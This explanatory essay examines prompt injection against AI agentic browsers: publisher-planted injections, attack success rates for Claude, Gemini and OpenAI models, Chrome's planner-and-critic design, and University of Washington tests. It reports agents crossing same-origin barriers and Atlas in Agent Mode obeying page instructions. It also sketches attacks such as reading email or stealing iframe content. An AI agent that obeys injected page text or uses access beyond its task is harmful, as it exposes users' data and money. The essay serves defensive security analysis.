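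The most relevant figure is a 38 percent drop in how often Google's AI Overviews cite articles in which a company ranks its own product first. The search specialist Lily Ray found this drop, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Enforcement may have caused it, though a general change in how Google chooses sources could have the same effect. The articles also make their claims to human readers, so the drop is poor evidence about hidden instructions.

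Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that, at the end of October, Google's John Mueller was still telling website owners that Google's systems would eventually catch up with such tactics. A delay would not be unusual. PPC Land notes that Google introduced a rule in March 2024 against publishing outsiders' content to exploit a site's good ranking, began enforcing it manually that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025.

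Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that Google had removed a lag that let penalised content keep appearing in AI Overviews and AI Mode. A penalty for an injection should now reach Google's AI answers sooner, but none of these reports is evidence that Google has yet imposed one.

### When the owner wrote the injection

When site owners add injections themselves to deter scrapers, there is no intruder to remove, and a notice would only tell them what they already know. They also may not have broken any rules.

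Publishers have a reasonable case for protecting their pages. They pay to produce and host material that AI companies can copy in bulk. They can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents don't consistently respect these files. Texts intended to protect personal information appeared on 1,501 hosts, and texts about copyright on 357. Some of the personal-information texts may come from individuals who don't want a model to learn their biography and have little power to negotiate with an AI company.

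Users have a case against injected text because it reaches both scrapers and assistants that are reading one page for one person. The user may have every right to read the page, and may even have paid for it, but could still get a useless summary without knowing why. About 53 percent of the injections contain no clear rule about access and are meant to spoil the AI's output instead. Another 598 are traps that expose automated visitors, for example by instructing an agent to contact another address. A harness can't easily distinguish such a request from an attempt to steal data.

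Protective injections don't protect publishers much, since models rarely obeyed injections in the summary tests. Khodayari and colleagues think current injections cause friction more than they provide control, and they don't blame either side.

A fair rule would probably distinguish an owner's terms from orders to sabotage the task. An agent can respect a ban on training and still summarise the page for its user, but not if it obeys an order to produce random numbers instead.

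Enforcing even this rule through search rankings would be contentious. Google develops AI products that read the web, so publishers could object that it was punishing them for resisting those products. A lower ranking would also reduce their human readership. Google could at least send a notice first, since some owners may not realise that text aimed at scrapers can also disrupt a reader's assistant. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google sent notices in spring 2026 before enforcing a rule against sites that interfere with the browser's back button.

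### Access rules that software can read

Khodayari and colleagues argue for machine-readable, enforceable access rules, so that publishers don't have to rely on injected text. The harness could read such a rule before passing the page to the model. Whether the agent complied would then depend on program code instead of how the model responded to a command.

A robots.txt file is already machine-readable, but it only lists which addresses named crawlers may visit. Suppose an owner wants to let assistants summarise a page for individual readers but doesn't want anyone to train a model on it. The owner can express this in the file only if AI companies use differently named programs for the two purposes. The researchers question whether the format is adequate for AI agents.

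Many operators already put their text in HTTP headers. About 96 percent of the header injections in the wider collection used one of two header names invented for addressing AI systems. A header could just as easily contain a standard code that states the owner's terms.

AI companies could ignore a better format, as some already ignore robots.txt. A site can refuse requests from an agent that identifies itself, but some agents don't. An agreed format would still help publishers, who would no longer depend on a method that models mostly ignore, and users, who would get a clear message that a site doesn't admit agents.

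A widely accepted standard that gave publishers a better way to state their terms would also make harmful injections easier to deal with. Hosts and search engines would have less reason to tolerate hidden commands to AI systems. Scanners would find fewer injections that publishers had written to protect their content, so a larger share of those they flagged would be attacks.

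## Patches, isolation and limits on what an agent may do

Blocklists, scanners and takedowns protect people only from pages that someone has recognised as harmful. Browser makers also changed the browser so that people could usually open an unrecognised harmful page safely. Companies that make browsing agents are now trying to do the same for agents.

### How browsers became harder to attack

A drive-by download needed a flaw to exploit, a way out of the browser and the ability to install a program. Automatic updates fixed known flaws, but not those the browser's maker didn't know about. Browsers that updated themselves silently, as Chrome already did in 2009, kept far more users on the latest version than browsers that people had to update by hand. Exploit kits later lost most of their market as outdated software became rarer, which is good evidence that keeping browsers up to date mattered.

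Sandboxing limits the damage from unknown flaws. A sandboxed browser handles each page in a process (a separately running part of the program) that can't save files or start other programs itself. It has to send those requests to a more trusted process, which allows only some of them. An attacker who takes over the page's process therefore needs another exploit to get out of it. The twenty-line script of 2007 needed only one flaw in Windows, while the Coruna kit needs a chain of several exploits to take over an iPhone. Computers and phones differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that an attack now takes much more work, which some attackers still do.

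Site isolation protects one site's data from another, even after an exploit has taken over a page's process. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes how browsers moved from running every page in a single process to one process per tab, then towards one per domain or embedded frame. According to Lee, Keum and colleagues, who study agentic browser security, this separation prevents a malicious site from reading other sites' sensitive data. Its effect on real attacks is hard to measure because a prevented theft leaves no infected computer to count. It would have done little against the drive-by downloads of 2007, which took over the whole computer.

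Browsers restricted and then removed plug-ins such as Java and Flash, which left attackers fewer programs to exploit. Automatic updates spread during the same years, so we can't tell from the decline of exploit kits how much each change contributed.

None of this stops a model from obeying a poisoned page. As OpenAI explains in a post on hardening its Atlas browser, the attacker targets the agent inside the browser instead of a flaw in the browser. The browser still needs its ordinary patches, but Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months out of date.

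### Training as a substitute for patching

Developers can train a model on injections that have worked before, but they can't make it ignore injections by rewriting a faulty line of code. According to Parker, Google trains Gemini this way and also uses spotlighting, which marks page content so that the model gives much more weight to the user's instructions. OpenAI gave Atlas a new model trained against attacks after its red team, employees who act as attackers, found weaknesses. ITPro reports that OpenAI also set up a "rapid response loop" to find and address further weaknesses. This resembles how browser makers find flaws and release fixes.

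A patch blocks a known browser exploit every time, but training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions planted in a web page. Developers therefore report an attack success rate, which depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The success rate was 8.0 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent against the model with improved safeguards.

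Newer models do much better. In 2026, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic lists resistance to injection among that model's largest improvements. But 129 scenarios can't establish that the success rate is zero everywhere. Even if they were a random sample of the situations an agent encounters, a perfect score would not be very surprising with up to about 2.3 percent of all such situations vulnerable.

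In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every type of injection test, including browser use. The model's system card, or safety report, also includes results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark uses 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on many models. The scenarios cover coding, software tools and computer use, in which a model operates a program's windows and buttons, but not browsing specifically. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

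| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection. However, Fable 5.1 was weaker in computer use, probably the closest of the three areas to browsing, than its average suggests. Attacks there succeeded 4.1 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero with software tools.

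These scores apply to a fixed set of attacks, and a new set can change them. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. Anthropic later reported 4.8 percent for the same model in a test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5 went from 2.8 to 6.5 percent. A safety filter also sent some requests in the later test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that this made no difference to robustness. The added attacks and scenarios therefore most likely explain the increases.

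A low attack success rate also offers less protection when an attacker can try many times. Someone who poisons a public page gets another attempt whenever an agent reads it. At a 0.1 percent success rate, a thousand agents each reading the page once would result in one successful attack on average.

OpenAI's models show a similar gap between attacks that a user types (direct) and attacks that arrive in outside content (indirect). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for indirect attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October scores for a newer model as 99.99 percent robustness against direct attacks and 97.13 percent against indirect ones, which implies that about 3 percent of the indirect attacks worked. The indirect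 score isn't comparable with the Gray Swan results because the tests differ. Anthropic has also released a newer model since its September tests, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### A second model that never sees the page

A sandbox works because the process that handles a hostile page can't act on the computer by itself. The design Parker described in December 2025 divides Chrome's agent in a similar way. The planner, a Gemini model, reads pages and proposes actions. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, must approve each action before the browser performs it.

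The critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which produces a different plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

A browser's trusted process follows fixed rules, while the critic is another model and can misjudge. The critic is also given less information than the planner, which protects it from the page but makes some bad actions hard to recognise, since an action can look reasonable without the context that prompted it.

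### Limits on which sites the agent can use

Ordinary site isolation would be too strict for an agent, which often has to carry information between sites. Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Google therefore limits each task to relevant origins, using what it calls Agent Origin Sets.

A gating function, which also never receives untrusted page content, decides which origins the task needs and puts them on two lists. The agent can only read origins on the first list, but it can also click and type on those on the second. Information can pass only from listed origins to those where the agent may act. Chrome doesn't show the model iframe content from unlisted origins. Before the planner can open a new origin, a version of the critic checks whether it is relevant, and a separate check applies to addresses the model has made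 up.

The first release had a simpler version of this that tracked only the origins where the agent could act. Parker explains that Google found it hard to get the balance right before seeing how the limits affected people's tasks.

### Removing abilities or asking first

Some developers have removed abilities from their agents altogether, much as browser makers removed plug-ins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks. Chrome's agent can't directly read a user's saved passwords.

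Other abilities are too useful to remove, so Chrome asks before the agent uses them, as browsers once did with plug-ins. The agent needs the user's permission to sign in to a site with Google Password Manager. It also "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment, a message or another important action, then ask permission or have the user complete the step. Parker writes "try" because Chrome relies partly on models to recognise these actions. The user can also follow the agent's steps in a log and stop the agent at any time.

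### Buying a T-shirt

Suppose a user asks Chrome's agent to buy a blue T-shirt. The agent opens a shop's page, where an attacker has planted injections in an advertisement and in a customer review.

The advertisement comes from another origin and appears in an iframe. Chrome's full design would hide it from the model because the task doesn't need it, but in the first release the model might still read it. In tests a few weeks after Parker's post, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome read iframes from other origins.

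The shop serves the review from its own origin, and the agent has to read that origin to find a shirt, so even the full origin limits would let the injection through. If Chrome's page classifier also missed the injection and the planner followed it, the outcome would depend on the request.

| What the injection asks the agent to do | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|
| Open the user's email | The origin check, since email has nothing to do with buying a shirt |
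| Post private information as a review on the shop's site | The critic, since the user didn't ask for a review |
| Sign in to the shop or pay | The request for the user's permission |
| Choose a more expensive blue T-shirt | Perhaps nothing until the user checks the price before paying |

The last request is difficult because adding a blue T-shirt to the cart is what the user wanted. The critic hasn't seen the page, so it can't compare the shirt with the others there. But the possible loss is much smaller than in the first two cases, and the user has a chance to prevent it.

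The same limits would probably have interrupted Brave's demonstration against Comet when the agent tried to open Gmail, which it didn't need in order to summarize a Reddit post. These are inferences from the design, and Parker gives no figures for how often the critic or the origin check decides correctly.

### What the University of Washington tested

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers on test pages they had built, to learn which of a browser's usual barriers would still hold if an injection succeeded. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets its agent act on pages.

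| Usual barrier | Where the agent could cross it |
|---|---|
| A page can't read an iframe from another origin | Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Comet |
| A page can't read other sites' tabs | Copilot in Edge, freely; Brave's Leo, Gemini and Claude, with the user's permission |
| The browser displays a typed password as dots | Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read it |
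| A page's scripts can't run inside another site's iframe | Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts there |
| Sites can't see one another's stored data | Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine information from different sites in their chat history |

An agent that can cross origins may ignore the same-origin policy if an injection succeeds, so the policy becomes only as reliable as the model's resistance to injections. Researchers demonstrated this with Atlas in Agent Mode. In one test, a page obtained the content of an iframe from another origin. In another, the iframe obtained the content of the page around it, a method an advertisement could in principle use to steal from a page that displays it.

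The evidence against the other browsers is weaker. When the researchers told the agents to do what a page instructed, Atlas in Agent Mode complied, but Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. They didn't look for more persuasive injections. They concluded that these three agents had the access a theft would require, not that a theft had worked.

Chat history creates a risk even without an injection. Suppose a user visits a fake bank site that lists a false telephone number. The agent might store the number, lose track of its source and supply it when the user later asks how to reach the bank. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not carry out this attack, but they saw Atlas confuse information from different tabs.

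Google, Microsoft and Brave responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack, and the University of Washington reports that Perplexity declined it too. Microsoft partly funded the research, but the results don't obviously favour it, since its Edge browser was the only one whose agent freely read tabs from several origins.

### What the limits cost

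Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the Washington tests and also the least capable. It gave its model a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarize the page, and it left out embedded frames. An injection could corrupt the summary, but because the model couldn't act on the page, it couldn't be tricked into spending the user's money or be used to shop for them.

The drawbacks of isolation can shrink when its designers have time to work on them. Moving iframes into separate processes broke the browser's search within a page, and engineers had to rebuild that feature so that it wouldn't leak information between processes. Wang and colleagues, who had found frequent violations of the same-origin policy in agentic browsers, built a similar protection into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. The protection reduced violations to zero on their own benchmark and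 added 2.07 to 5.79 percent to running time.

They found no significant difference in how well the agent performed its tasks. This is encouraging, though such a test can miss a small loss. It also conflicts somewhat with the University of Washington's view that there is no clear way to solve these problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Both could be right if the test tasks seldom required an agent to move private information between sites.

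Confirmations take the user's attention. If the agent asks about every step, the user might as well do the task themselves, but if it rarely asks, a harmful action may get through. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent requests make them less careful. Chrome limits this problem by asking mainly at points such as payment, where people expect to stop and check. The check will still fail if the user approves out of habit, or if the injection has changed something the confirmation doesn't show.

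### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for its failure. He recommends relying mostly on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, and monitoring for failed actions, which may show that an attacker is refining an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may not be a good use of a language model.

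The software developer Willison (2025) objects to treating a defence that works 99 percent of the time as a security fix. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers use them correctly, and correcting a mistake restores full protection. He argues that if they worked only 99 percent of the time, nothing that relied on SQL databases would be safe.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker. A company that lets its staff issue refunds knows that some customers will lie and that staff won't catch every lie, so it limits the refunds they can give and flags suspicious requests. In ChatGPT, OpenAI similarly looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The system can then control the action even when it doesn't detect the deception.

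These positions overlap, since David C also recommends limits and OpenAI accepts that some injections will succeed. They place different emphasis on the risk that remains. Part of the case for layers is that their failure rates multiply if the failures are unrelated. For example, if 1 percent of injections fooled the planner and the critic missed a tenth of the resulting actions, only one injection in a thousand would succeed. But the failures may be related, because a well-written lie that makes a payment look like part of the task could fool both models, and perhaps the user as well. Willison's objection is therefore strongest where every layer depends on the judgement of a model or a person, and weaker where fixed code blocks an action regardless of the model's output.

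David C favours a stricter rule from an online discussion, under which a model that processes information from someone has only that person's privileges. An agent that had read a stranger's review could then do no more than the stranger could. This would prevent the theft of the user's email, but it would also stop the agent from buying the T-shirt on the user's account. Chrome's design is a compromise, since the agent keeps some of the user's authority but can use it only on relevant sites and must ask about the most serious actions.

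Whether that is enough depends on the task. A user who asks for a price comparison without logging in anywhere risks little, but the risk is much greater if the agent can read email and send messages. Published tests don't yet show how often Chrome's layers would fail together. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now. That advice seems too broad if it includes agents like Firefox's, which can only summarize, but reasonable for an agent that can act in every account where its user is logged in.
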